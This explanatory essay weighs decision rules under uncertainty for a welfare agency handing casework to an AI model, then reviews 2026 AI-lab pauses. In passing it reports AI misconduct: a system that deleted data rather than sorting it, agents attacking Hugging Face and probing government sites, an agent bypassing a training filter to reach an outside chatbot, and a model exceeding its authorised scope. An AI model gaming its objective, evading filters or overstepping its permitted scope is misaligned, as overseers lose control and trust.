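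In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does explain it. A person keeps every probability she considers reasonable, works out the expected value of an option under each of them, and judges the option by the lowest result. If C is the set of probability distributions p that she takes seriously and u(a) is the score of option a, she chooses the option with the highest value of

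min over p in C of E_p[u(a)]

Suppose she thinks the share of red balls in the second urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If a winning bet pays $100, the expected value of betting on either colour could be as low as $30 with the second urn, but it is $50 with the first.

For the welfare agency, suppose ordinary failure stays at 9% and the director can give only a range for r.

| Range for r | Lowest expected score, full delegation | Lowest expected score, staged delegation | Choice |
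|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | 67.2 | 63.4 | Full delegation |
| 0.5% to 6% | 23.2 | 57.4 | Staged delegation |
| 0.5% to 50% | −460.8 | −8.6 | No AI |

If she can't rule out any probability, the rule becomes maximin. Maximin therefore suits complete ignorance, and any evidence that narrows the range of probabilities is a reason to move away from it.

The least favourable probabilities can also differ between options. In the milder version of the epidemic, refusing AI scores −500. If the chance of that epidemic is between 0% and 5%, and r is between 0.5% and 6%, full delegation has its lowest expected score, 23.2, when r is 6%. Refusing AI has its lowest, −25, when the chance of the epidemic is 5%. Staging's lowest expected score is higher than both, at 56.4, so she chooses staging. The rule treats the dangers of acting and refusing alike, unlike a rule that is cautious only about new technology.

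Critics of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule object that it ignores the favourable end of the range. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had already suggested taking a weighted average of the best and worst results. If the director applies his method to the 0.5% to 6% range, she should choose full delegation unless she gives the worst result at least 35% of the weight. The evidence doesn't determine the weight, so the calculation mostly shows how pessimistic she has to be to prefer staging.

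In practice, the highest estimate in the range usually determines the decision, and it tends to come from the least reliable reference class. An official who wants to stop the handover only has to get one alarming class included. The director should therefore say which class, if dropped, would change her choice.

### What the precautionary principle asks for

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Governments agreed to a weak one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Under this version, the AI supplier couldn't refuse monthly checks by arguing that nobody had proved the model would drift, but the agency could still choose any of its three options.

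The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners drew up in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions even before anyone has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Applied strictly, the statement might forbid an irreversible handover, because the King Lear problem may leave a supplier with no way to prove how its model will behave once humans can't overrule it.

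The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to say when such caution is reasonable. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the amount that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

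Gardiner added that the danger must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone who didn't know the odds would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of the bullet.

The welfare director's choice between full delegation and refusing AI doesn't fit these conditions, because she cares a great deal about paying sick people correctly and quickly. Her choice between full delegation and staging fits much better. With staging, she gives up at most 30 points, and her worst outcome is 920 points higher than under full delegation. So Gardiner's argument gives her a reason to hand over the work slowly and keep the caseworkers, but not to keep AI out.

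Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met his conditions. Sunstein remarks that the crops now look badly out of date as an example, as do the nuclear power stations that Jon Elster discussed in similar terms. People who apply the conditions to AI could make the same mistake, particularly in judging whether the worst outcome is realistic.

Sunstein proposes a precautionary principle for catastrophes. He argues that regulators who lack probabilities can often still ask how much worse one worst case is than another, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option scores between −5 and 10 and another between −6 and 15. Maximin favours the first, but that choice is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a lot, for example if it means life or death. He would be inclined to allow a technology that might bring in $2 billion a year and at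 worst lose $10 million.

This is a rough cost–benefit analysis without odds. It works only if people can say how much worse one outcome is than another, not just rank them. At the agency, it clearly favours staging over full delegation. It gives no clear answer between staging and refusing AI, because the director would give up a possible gain of 70 to avoid a possible loss of 80.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

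One old objection to a rule against anything that could cause a catastrophe is that acting and not acting could both cause one. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives the example of research on new pathogens, which might help to stop the next pandemic or might start it. Such a rule would forbid both doing the research and banning it. AI raises the same problem, since it might find cures for terrible diseases or destroy humanity.

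The objection is decisive against a blanket rule of that kind, but not against maximin, because someone using maximin can still compare how bad the two worst cases are. Maximin fails to rank two options only when their worst cases are equally bad, though Phillips-Robins points out that this could happen often. No policy against pandemics removes the possibility of a terrible one, so a minister who looks only at worst cases cannot choose between vaccines and better ventilation. She could choose whichever makes the worst case less likely, but then she would be using probabilities again.

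Critics also say that only someone with an unlimited fear of risk would follow maximin. Phillips-Robins imagines a drug that would save thousands of people from heart disease but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. A regulator following maximin would have to reject it. Sunstein's reply to such cases is that maximin is for situations where the probabilities are unknown, and the drug's risk has a known probability. That is a good reply, but it means maximin would apply to few cases. Sunstein himself thinks complete Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually at least place a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%.

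The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst-case outcomes of AI would mean giving up very large gains in money, health and safety. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown odds and many lesser dangers with known odds. If it spends all it can on eliminating one possible catastrophe, it may have nothing left to address an extremely bad outcome with a 90% chance of happening.

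Gardiner avoids this by applying maximin only where people care little about the gains. Critics then call his version trivial, since people don't need a philosophical argument to give up a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. The welfare agency example shows why it isn't completely trivial. Thirty points might mean that thousands of families wait an extra year for quicker decisions. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that loss is small, but they could at least measure it.

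### Pascal's mugging

Expected value also has a problem, which is that a large enough payoff can outweigh any doubt about whether it will happen. In one thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a vastly larger sum. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can always name a sum that makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. In the same way, anybody could block any project by suggesting that it might end the world, so caution about AI would need almost no evidence.

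Pascal's mugging works only if the stake is allowed to grow without limit, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. The judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. At that value, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected cost of $600,000, which is too little to stop anyone building a particle collider. A one-in-a-million chance has an expected cost of $600 million, which might be enough.

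Phillips-Robins suggests that belief should fall as claims become more extravagant. Suppose the director gives a 1-in-10 chance to a supplier's claim that its product will save 1,000 lives, so she expects it to save 100. If she divides that probability by twenty each time the claim grows tenfold, the expected number falls to 50 for a claim of 10,000 lives and 25 for a claim of 100,000, so exaggerating hurts the supplier's case. But if she divides it by only five, the expected number doubles at each step, and the supplier can persuade her by making the claim large enough.

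The seemingly simpler rule of ignoring all probabilities below some limit could let a company split a 1-in-100,000 risk into twenty separate risks of 1 in 2 million and get each of them ignored. Phillips-Robins also describes a chain of choices that begins with a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives. At each step, the chance falls by a thousandth of one per cent and the number of lives rises enormously. The chance is only a half after about 69,000 steps, and one in a million after about 1.4 million. Each step looks like an improvement, so anyone who refuses the final gamble has to say which step was a mistake.

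Nobody has a fully satisfying solution. As a practical safeguard, Phillips-Robins says officials should also make a plausible case in words whenever a calculation depends heavily on tiny chances of enormous effects. The agency would describe how the irreparable failure could happen and why the usual remedies wouldn't stop it.

The mugging also has limited relevance to most arguments about AI. Even the superforecasters, who were the sceptics in the 2022 tournament, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and people take precautions against far smaller risks. In the agency's table, the director's choice depends on a 2.4% chance of a loss ten times as large as the best possible gain, which is an ordinary trade-off. The objection would be strong against a proposal to ban a technology because of a minuscule chance of catastrophe.

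### The legal argument about AI

American lawyers disagree about whether officials should use these rules at all. Phillips-Robins prefers benefit–cost analysis, in which officials put a value on each effect of a policy and multiply that value by the effect's probability. He calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. By "deep uncertainty" he means Knightian uncertainty, not disagreements about models or values.

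His argument starts from the economist Milton Friedman's claim that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event they can conceive of. New Yorkers may say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the train, so they must think the chance is very small. Another argument comes from betting. Suppose an official would sell a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if a disaster happens, and another for $40 that pays $100 if it doesn't. Someone who buys both spends $80 and collects $100, so the official loses $20 whether or not the disaster happens. To avoid such losses, the official needs prices that add up the way probabilities do.

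She could also avoid the loss by charging more for each ticket. If she thinks the chance of disaster is between 20% and 60%, she can ask $60 for the first and $80 for the second, and nobody can exploit her. Phillips-Robins answers that policymakers can't turn down bets, because doing nothing about a danger is also a choice. He is right that they have to choose, but we can infer very little about their probabilities from the choice. A director who chooses staging is acting as if r were somewhere between 2.4% and 44%, and her decision doesn't support any one figure in that range over the others.

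Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities but denies that this makes those probabilities worth acting on. He gives the example of his two Labradors, which behave as if they had estimated the danger from passing cars. Phillips-Robins replies that poor estimates should be improved, and that people who rely on precaution have the same biases as people who calculate. This is persuasive where better estimates are available, but less so for a national handover, where the relevant evidence may arrive only after the decision.

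Tokson (2024) makes the most direct legal case for maximin in AI policy in the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson replies that governments already regulate climate change and pandemics without exact odds. He argues that when a new technology carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe, officials should choose the policy with the best worst case without waiting for better estimates.

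Tokson also argues that experts can estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the chances that someone builds superhuman AI, that its goals conflict with ours, and that this leads to extinction. He finds evidence for each part. For example, developers trained one AI system to sort data quickly, and it learned to delete the data instead.

This weakens his case for maximin, which is most plausible when there are no probabilities to use. If someone puts the three chances at 50–95%, 10–60% and 5–50%, multiplying them gives a result between 0.25% and 28.5%. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can use a range even that wide, so it would suit Tokson's evidence better than maximin does. He also says that most AI experts put the risk of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more. The evidence is more mixed, since the median specialist in the 2022 tournament said about 3%.

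Maximin may also support stronger measures than Tokson has in mind. He welcomed SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that would have required developers of the most advanced models to take basic safety precautions. If misaligned AI is the worst case and a total ban would prevent it, maximin favours the ban. Tokson accepts that the uncertain benefits of AI could outweigh its uncertain harms, but maximin does not weigh benefits against harms.

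#### What became of the US guidance

Phillips-Robins wanted to add advice on catastrophes to Circular A-4, in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations. He wanted agencies to calculate costs and benefits even for extreme risks, and also to explain their decisions in words. OMB (2023) replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version covered proposed rules from March 2024, but OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. The 2003 advice on delay that Sunstein quotes is therefore in force again.

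The reversal was mainly about how to count ordinary benefits. According to E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*, the 2023 version gave more weight to the benefits of regulation. President Trump withdrew it in an order that aimed to remove ten rules for each new one. Susan Dudley, who once led the White House office that reviews regulations, called this the right thing to do.

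Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on a benefit of its air pollution rules, preventing illness, because it thought the figures looked more certain than they were. The agency will still count the reduction in emissions while it looks for another method. The article says the standards themselves remain because the law on air pollution doesn't require the agency to weigh industry's costs against such values.

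Both sides of the AI debate risk misleading readers when they put numbers on only some effects of a decision. If officials put a dollar figure on a rule's costs but not its benefits, a hurried reader may treat the benefits as zero. A welfare agency could make the same mistake with a handover to AI if it reported the savings to the nearest thousand dollars but called the chance of irreparable failure "uncertain". Giving a wide range for that chance would be more honest than giving no number.

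### How unlikely must a disaster be before people can ignore it?

Tokson and Gardiner both set aside dangers that are too implausible, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. Phillips-Robins objects that the right cut-off depends on the danger. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power station might be acceptable while a 0.001% risk of a dangerous pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not.

Under Price's rule, the worse a harm is, the less probable it must be before anyone can ignore it. This has the same implication, and the agency's table supports the rule. If the loss from full delegation grows and nothing else changes, the chance of irreparable failure at which the director should switch to staging falls almost in proportion.

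| Score if full delegation fails beyond repair | Chance above which staging is better |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | about 2.4% |
| −10,000 | about 0.23% |
| −100,000 | about 0.023% |

So the rule doesn't need maximin or any special fear of catastrophe. Ordinary expected value is enough.

Price also argues that people who want to dismiss a threat to humanity need a much better case than people who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing a threat would be far worse than wrongly investigating one. Hospitals examine many healthy people with chest pain so as not to miss a heart attack, and criminal courts acquit some guilty people so as not to convict innocent ones. In both cases, the side whose mistake would do more damage needs the stronger evidence. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for calling fears of such threats fearmongering without assembling that kind of evidence.

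His example of the Space Shuttle shows how badly an organisation can misjudge a risk. Before *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while engineers put the actual chance at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and lost the crews of two, which is close to the rate the engineers expected. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers who had warned about the seals lost the argument to managers under pressure to fly.

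Price's proposed standard for AI is harder to apply. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he treats this rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. A strict calculation would set a much lower limit. If a typical crash kills 150 people, a danger to 8 billion people would need a chance of about 1 in 500 trillion to match the expected deaths per flight. No safety argument about AI is reliable enough to support either figure. As a condition for going ahead, the standard would rule out a great deal, and refusing AI might fail it too if refusal carried any risk of a comparable disaster. The standard is reasonable as a test of which dangers deserve investigation, and using it that way takes fairly little effort.

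The amount of evidence should also rise with the stakes. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note that aviation-level reliability takes much more rigour than everyday reliability. They worry that safety documents written partly by AI can look coherent when no human properly understands them. They propose that whoever approves a system should state what she does and doesn't understand, in a form that others can challenge. They have not yet tried out the tests that would show whether she understands it. Even so, a director who can't explain why her model is unlikely to fail irreparably has a good reason not to use a low probability for that failure.

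### Matching the rule to the situation

The director can start by finding the probabilities at which her choice would change, because this often makes arguing about which decision rule to use unnecessary. If every reasonable estimate of r lies between 3% and 40%, she can choose staging. If the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, the right rule depends on what she knows and what she could lose.

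| Situation | Rule to use | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good records give reliable probabilities | Expected value | A flaw in the model may matter more than the calculated risk |
| Evidence supports only a range of probabilities | Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule | One weak reference class can set the top of the range |
| There are no usable probabilities, the worst case is unacceptable and caution costs little | Maximin | A disaster caused by refusing may be missing from the table |
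| There are no usable probabilities, and both acting and refusing could cost a lot | Minimax regret | Adding an option that nobody wants can change the choice |
| The result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss | Expected value, with a written account of how the loss would happen | Bigger claims can win without better evidence |
| The parties disagree about the model or the values | Robust decision making | A policy that everyone can tolerate may give up large benefits |
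| Nobody has yet decided whether a danger deserves study | Price's rule | Officials may treat a reason to investigate as a reason to ban |

The argument for caution from unknown odds is therefore strongest against a complete and permanent handover, provided that a slower one would secure most of the benefits. It is much weaker as an argument for keeping AI out. That conclusion requires showing either that refusing is safe and the lost benefits are small, or that the chance of irreparable failure is very high.

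## Delegating in steps and revising the policy

A slow handover gives the welfare director time to learn about the AI model before she commits to it, but claimants wait longer for any benefit it brings. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to weigh this trade-off by studying irreversible projects such as building on wild land. They showed that keeping a choice open has a value, called option value, if people will know more later.

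### When waiting is worth its cost

Suppose a handover earns 10 points this year. After that it brings 100 if the AI model is sound and −500 if it is not. The director could instead spend the year on a test that detects an unsound model with probability q. She would lose the 10 points, but if the test found a fault she could refuse the model and score 0. (These scores are made up, and the test never rejects a sound model.) If p is the chance that the model is unsound, the expected scores are

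acting now: 10 + 100(1 − p) − 500p = 110 − 600p

waiting: 100(1 − p) − 500p(1 − q) = 100 − 600p + 500pq

Waiting is better when 500pq exceeds 10, that is, when pq exceeds 0.02. If p is 10%, waiting is better only if q exceeds 20%. If she learns nothing from the delay, she just loses 10 points. If p is below 2%, even a perfect test doesn't justify waiting a year.

When both scores are below zero, she should refuse the model.

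| Chance that the model is unsound (p) | Best choice |
|---|---|
| 1% | Act now, however good the test is |
| 5% | Act now if q is below 40%, otherwise wait |
| 10% | Act now if q is below 20%, otherwise wait |
| 20% | Refuse if q is below 20%, otherwise wait |
| 30% | Refuse if q is below 53%, otherwise wait |
| 50% | Refuse if q is below 80%, otherwise wait |

Acting now stops being worthwhile when p reaches about 18%. Above that, refusing is best if q is below 1.2 − 0.2/p, because even a clean test should not persuade her to go ahead with the handover. For example, if p is 30% and q is 40%, a clean result lowers the chance of an unsound model only to about 20%, and the handover is worthwhile only if that chance is below 16.7%. She should therefore refuse without testing, even if testing feels like a reasonable compromise.

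False alarms make waiting less attractive. At p = 10% and q = 50%, waiting beats acting now by 15 points. If the test also rejected one sound model in five, she would lose 18 points to false alarms, and acting now would be slightly better.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let B(1) be the later benefit with the project and B(0) the later benefit without it. The option value is

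E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

The first term is what people can expect if they learn the truth before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they choose based on averages. The difference is never negative. At p = 10%, a perfect test gives 90 − 40 = 50 points. A test with q = 20% gives 10, equal to the loss from the year's delay. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with averages and so left this value out. He also stresses that postponing a decision gains nothing unless people learn by waiting. The OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis likewise makes this value depend on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

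Option value therefore supports caution less strongly than it first appears to. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be right. Irreversibility lowers the expected benefit of acting, and people then weigh the reduced benefit against the costs as usual. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

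### Learning that requires a pilot

People can often learn about wild land without building on it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of biologists who study the medicinal uses of its plants. But an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. When people can learn only by acting, the case for some action is stronger, and how much action they need depends on how quickly further action stops teaching them anything new.

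The welfare director needs both kinds of learning. She can test the AI model on old files, but only live decisions will show her whether sick people appeal against its refusals. Suppose p is 10% and a study of old files would detect one in ten unsound models. Waiting for that study scores 45, less than the 50 from acting now. A pilot in a tenth of the districts might detect six in ten. It would immediately earn 1 of the 10 points lost by waiting, and cost 2 in extra staff. An unsound model might do 50 points of damage during the pilot, an expected loss of 5. The pilot would score 64, the highest of the three options.

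Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar result for companies. A pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Tewari also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full deployment. Suppose next year's models turn out to be worth 10 points more to the agency than expected, and a system installed today could use 30% of that improvement. The director would gain 3 points from the improvement by acting now, but 8 on average by waiting if she had an 80% chance of adopting next year's model. Tewari, who works for an investment firm, leaves out competition, and a company afraid of losing customers might reasonably deploy sooner.

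Lessons from a pilot can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies when an AI developer should set aside extra time for safety research. Early research protects people for longer, but some of its lessons may not apply to stronger models. Postponing it is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early lessons would have become outdated. Even then it may not be worthwhile, because people go without protection in the meantime and existing models remain dangerous during the pause. If a supplier will soon replace its model, a pilot of the current one teaches the agency lasting lessons about claimants and staff but few about the next model's faults, so each new version needs its own test.

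### Finding a boundary instead of making a forecast

People who can't agree on p can still use the condition that p·q must exceed 0.02. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues proposed for deep uncertainty, is a method for finding boundaries like this one. Analysts usually run it on a computer with thousands of possible futures, but the same example is enough to show the steps.

1. **Frame the decision.** The people involved list the policies, the uncertain quantities, a formula that links them to results, and what they would accept. Here the policies are to act now, to refuse, or to test for a year and hand over if the test finds nothing. A policy is acceptable if it falls no more than 20 points short of the best one.
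2. **Try every combination.** Analysts score each policy for values of p from 0% to 50% and q from 0% to 100%, without saying which values are likely.
3. **Find where each policy fails.** Refusing fails whenever p is below 15%. Acting now fails when p·q exceeds 0.06 or p exceeds about 22%. Testing first is never more than 10 points worse than acting now, but it fails when the AI model is probably unsound and the test is poor. With a useless test it fails once p exceeds 20%, and with q = 50% it fails once p exceeds 34%.
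4. **Repair the policy and run it again.** The director could plant known faults in a copy of the model and improve the test until it catches at least half of them. If that took another year, it would cost another 10 points.
5. **Choose, and set signposts.** Officials decide which remaining failures they can live with, and pick early signs that would tell them to reconsider.

They end up knowing the values of p and q for which each policy works. An official who thinks p is 8% and another who thinks it is 16% would both choose to test first if q is 50%, so they would do better to argue about whether the test can detect a fault, which they can investigate.

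The map can mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast, because the share of combinations in which acting now is best depends on the range of p the analysts chose. That share is about 13% above. If the analysts had stopped at p = 20%, acting now would have been best in about 32% of combinations, even with the same AI model.

#### Has anyone used it for AI policy?

Recent papers on AI policy recommend the method more often than they report results from it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes using it to test developers' safety policies against failures that they don't clearly cover, such as a model that escapes from its developer but cannot improve itself. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments use it to choose which emergency capabilities to pay for, and review those choices whenever conditions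 cross a threshold agreed beforehand.

RAND has run exercises in which participants advise a simulated US National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes scenarios that also serve as signposts toward a future transformed by AI. Such exercises let people practise decisions, but people can't map thousands of futures by discussing a few scenarios. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal on LessWrong, calls for computer models that could map that many. Its author knew of nobody using such models in AI governance.

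The main obstacle is that there is no accepted model of what a handover would do. Climate researchers are better placed because they can list rival versions of each part of a climate–economy model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all of them. A computer could run the director's formula 10,000 times with different values of p and q, but every run would assume that she can still refuse the AI model after the test without losing anything.

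Suppose the caseworkers leave during the test year, so that refusing the model afterwards scores −300 instead of 0. Waiting is then better than acting now only if p·q exceeds 0.05. At p = 10%, the test has to catch more than half of unsound models instead of more than a fifth. Rerunning the original formula would not reveal this, because it scores refusal at 0.

Lempert, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, accepts that experts are sure to be surprised and recommends using several models and involving the public. The director could ask caseworkers, claimants and tribunal judges how they think the handover would go wrong, then redo the calculation for each account. This would help, but all three groups could miss the same thing. The LessWrong proposal warns that think tanks using the same computer model might make the same mistakes, and that signposts may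 appear too late where governments or companies keep information secret.

### A handover the agency could reverse

A public institution can apply these lessons by running reversible pilots, retaining staff, using varied suppliers, setting measurable conditions for stopping, and regularly testing the old system. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes a framework with some similar measures for ministries and courts, but has not tested it. Ministries and courts would classify each use of AI partly by how reversible its errors are, set triggers that suspend a system automatically, and review everything every three or six months.

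The agency could begin with one district in twenty, then five, then ten. Each stage should last long enough to reveal the slowest-developing fault the director hopes to find. Tests on old records can't replace these pilots. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool that seemed to predict sepsis accurately but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A benefits model could similarly learn from notes that caseworkers wrote after they had already decided.

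Some faults appear only when every district uses the model, so the last stage is riskier than the first. The director could permanently leave a tenth of claims with caseworkers, which would let her compare their decisions with the model's and help them keep some of their skills. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 4% of claims and the model 2%, leaving them that tenth would cause 100 extra wrong refusals a month.

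She can estimate how much human capacity to keep. If a claim takes twenty minutes and a caseworker works 140 hours a month, deciding 50,000 claims a month takes about 119 caseworkers. If she keeps 30 and has to switch the model off, they can decide 12,600 claims a month, and the backlog grows by 37,400 a month. If hiring and training replacements takes six months, more than 220,000 people will be waiting by then. She should base the pace of the handover on how quickly she could rebuild the staff, and decide beforehand whose claims would be decided first.

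Using several suppliers gives her less protection than it seems to, because different models often make the same mistakes. She should test every supplier's system on the same settled cases and compare the wrong answers. Contracts should let her move the agency's data to another supplier and replace one model without rebuilding everything around it.

A stop condition needs a threshold chosen before the results come in. Suppose caseworkers recheck 500 of a model's decisions at random each month, and its true error rate is 2%, which is acceptable. If the model is stopped after any month with more than 16 errors, there is about a 79% chance that it will be stopped at some point in five years through chance alone. Requiring two such months in a row lowers this to about 4%. If the error rate rose to 5%, the two-month rule would still have a more than 90% chance of stopping the model within two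 months.

The director could test whether she can restore the old system by switching the model off in one district for a week without warning. She would measure how many claims the caseworkers decide, how often they are wrong and whether payments still go out.

| Safeguard | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible pilot | The agency chooses easy districts or expands too soon | Error rates rise as harder districts join |
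| Retained staff | Caseworkers lose practice or defer to the model | They take longer, and they miss errors planted in the model's answers |
| Varied suppliers | Suppliers build on the same underlying model | Their systems give the same wrong answers |
| Stop condition | Managers raise the limit or grant exceptions | The limit changes soon after a bad month |
| Restoration test | Managers choose the best staff and a quiet week | An unannounced test gives much worse results |

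### Resilience and narrower restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into coping with harm than into restricting AI beforehand. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Electric power took almost forty years to show up in productivity figures, partly because factories needed new layouts. On this view, governments usually have time to notice problems and respond.

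They recommend that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. Governments could fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and tell researchers what evidence would be useful. In the director's example, these measures raise q. They also recommend building resilience, the ability to limit the damage from shocks and recover from them. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a free press and technical expertise in government would help whatever happens to AI, so they call these "no regret" policies.

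Whether other measures are wise depends on which forecast is right. Encouraging competition and openly available models would prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but might make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these measures cautiously and prepare to change course. They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organizations, partly because many services would then rely on the same model and share its weaknesses, just as computers running Microsoft Windows shared weaknesses that worms exploited in the 2000s.

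In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add that developers become harder to control as AI gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. At the welfare agency, a law could require humans to decide the most complicated claims, an emergency payment could support people while they appeal, and a fund could compensate anyone wrongly refused.

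Most of this would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the speed of AI. But resilience is least reassuring at the third degree of delegation, where humans can no longer take the work back, because recovery needs institutions that can still act. Slow average adoption across the economy also doesn't protect an agency that hands over all its claims in one contract. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise mainly from deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing at OpenAI.

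A middle position is to restrict AI only where someone can identify and measure the danger. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* favours such narrow restrictions over broad ones based on hypothetical risks. For example, developers could block questions about biological weapons to give governments time to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The author, who writes in a personal capacity but has ties to OpenAI, worries that broad controls would concentrate power and that measures against one danger often make another worse.

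Narrow restrictions are easier to justify to the people they bind, and easier to lift when the danger passes. But a rule that takes effect only after a measurement can't protect against a fault that appears only after humans lose control. The agency could use measured error rates to decide when to expand a reversible pilot, but still keep some caseworkers however low those rates fall.

### Did stop conditions hold in 2026?

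A stop condition is useful only if people obey it when stopping is expensive. AI developers had already promised to halt work or withhold models if their safeguards weren't ready. Mengesha argues that companies resist firm conditions like these because moving fast wins customers and vague commitments leave managers more room to bargain.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits that account. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this, since a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But it also makes the promise weakest when competition is closest and companies are most tempted to neglect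 safety.

Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work that summer. Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI (September 2026) said in *Path to Astra* that it held back its largest planned run of one kind of training until 28 August. Anthropic (August 2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

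A wider pause followed in September. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an agent that got past a filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

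These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes stop despite competition, even after weakening a promise to do so, but they are poor evidence that companies will follow a stop condition set in advance. The main pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the companies themselves decided what to pause and for how long. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition outsiders can't measure.

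Crossing a formal threshold had a milder effect. On 1 September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, reserving its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Such limits may be sensible, but they are little evidence of whether OpenAI would obey a threshold that required it to stop.

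The summer pauses were also short, and the two companies had trouble at about the same time, so neither was paused for long while the other moved ahead. A pause of many months by one company would be a harder test. It might not even reduce competition. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that companies that stop training new models but keep selling old ones could compete harder for customers before training resumes. The essay adds that inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from work on more powerful models, or training from ordinary use.

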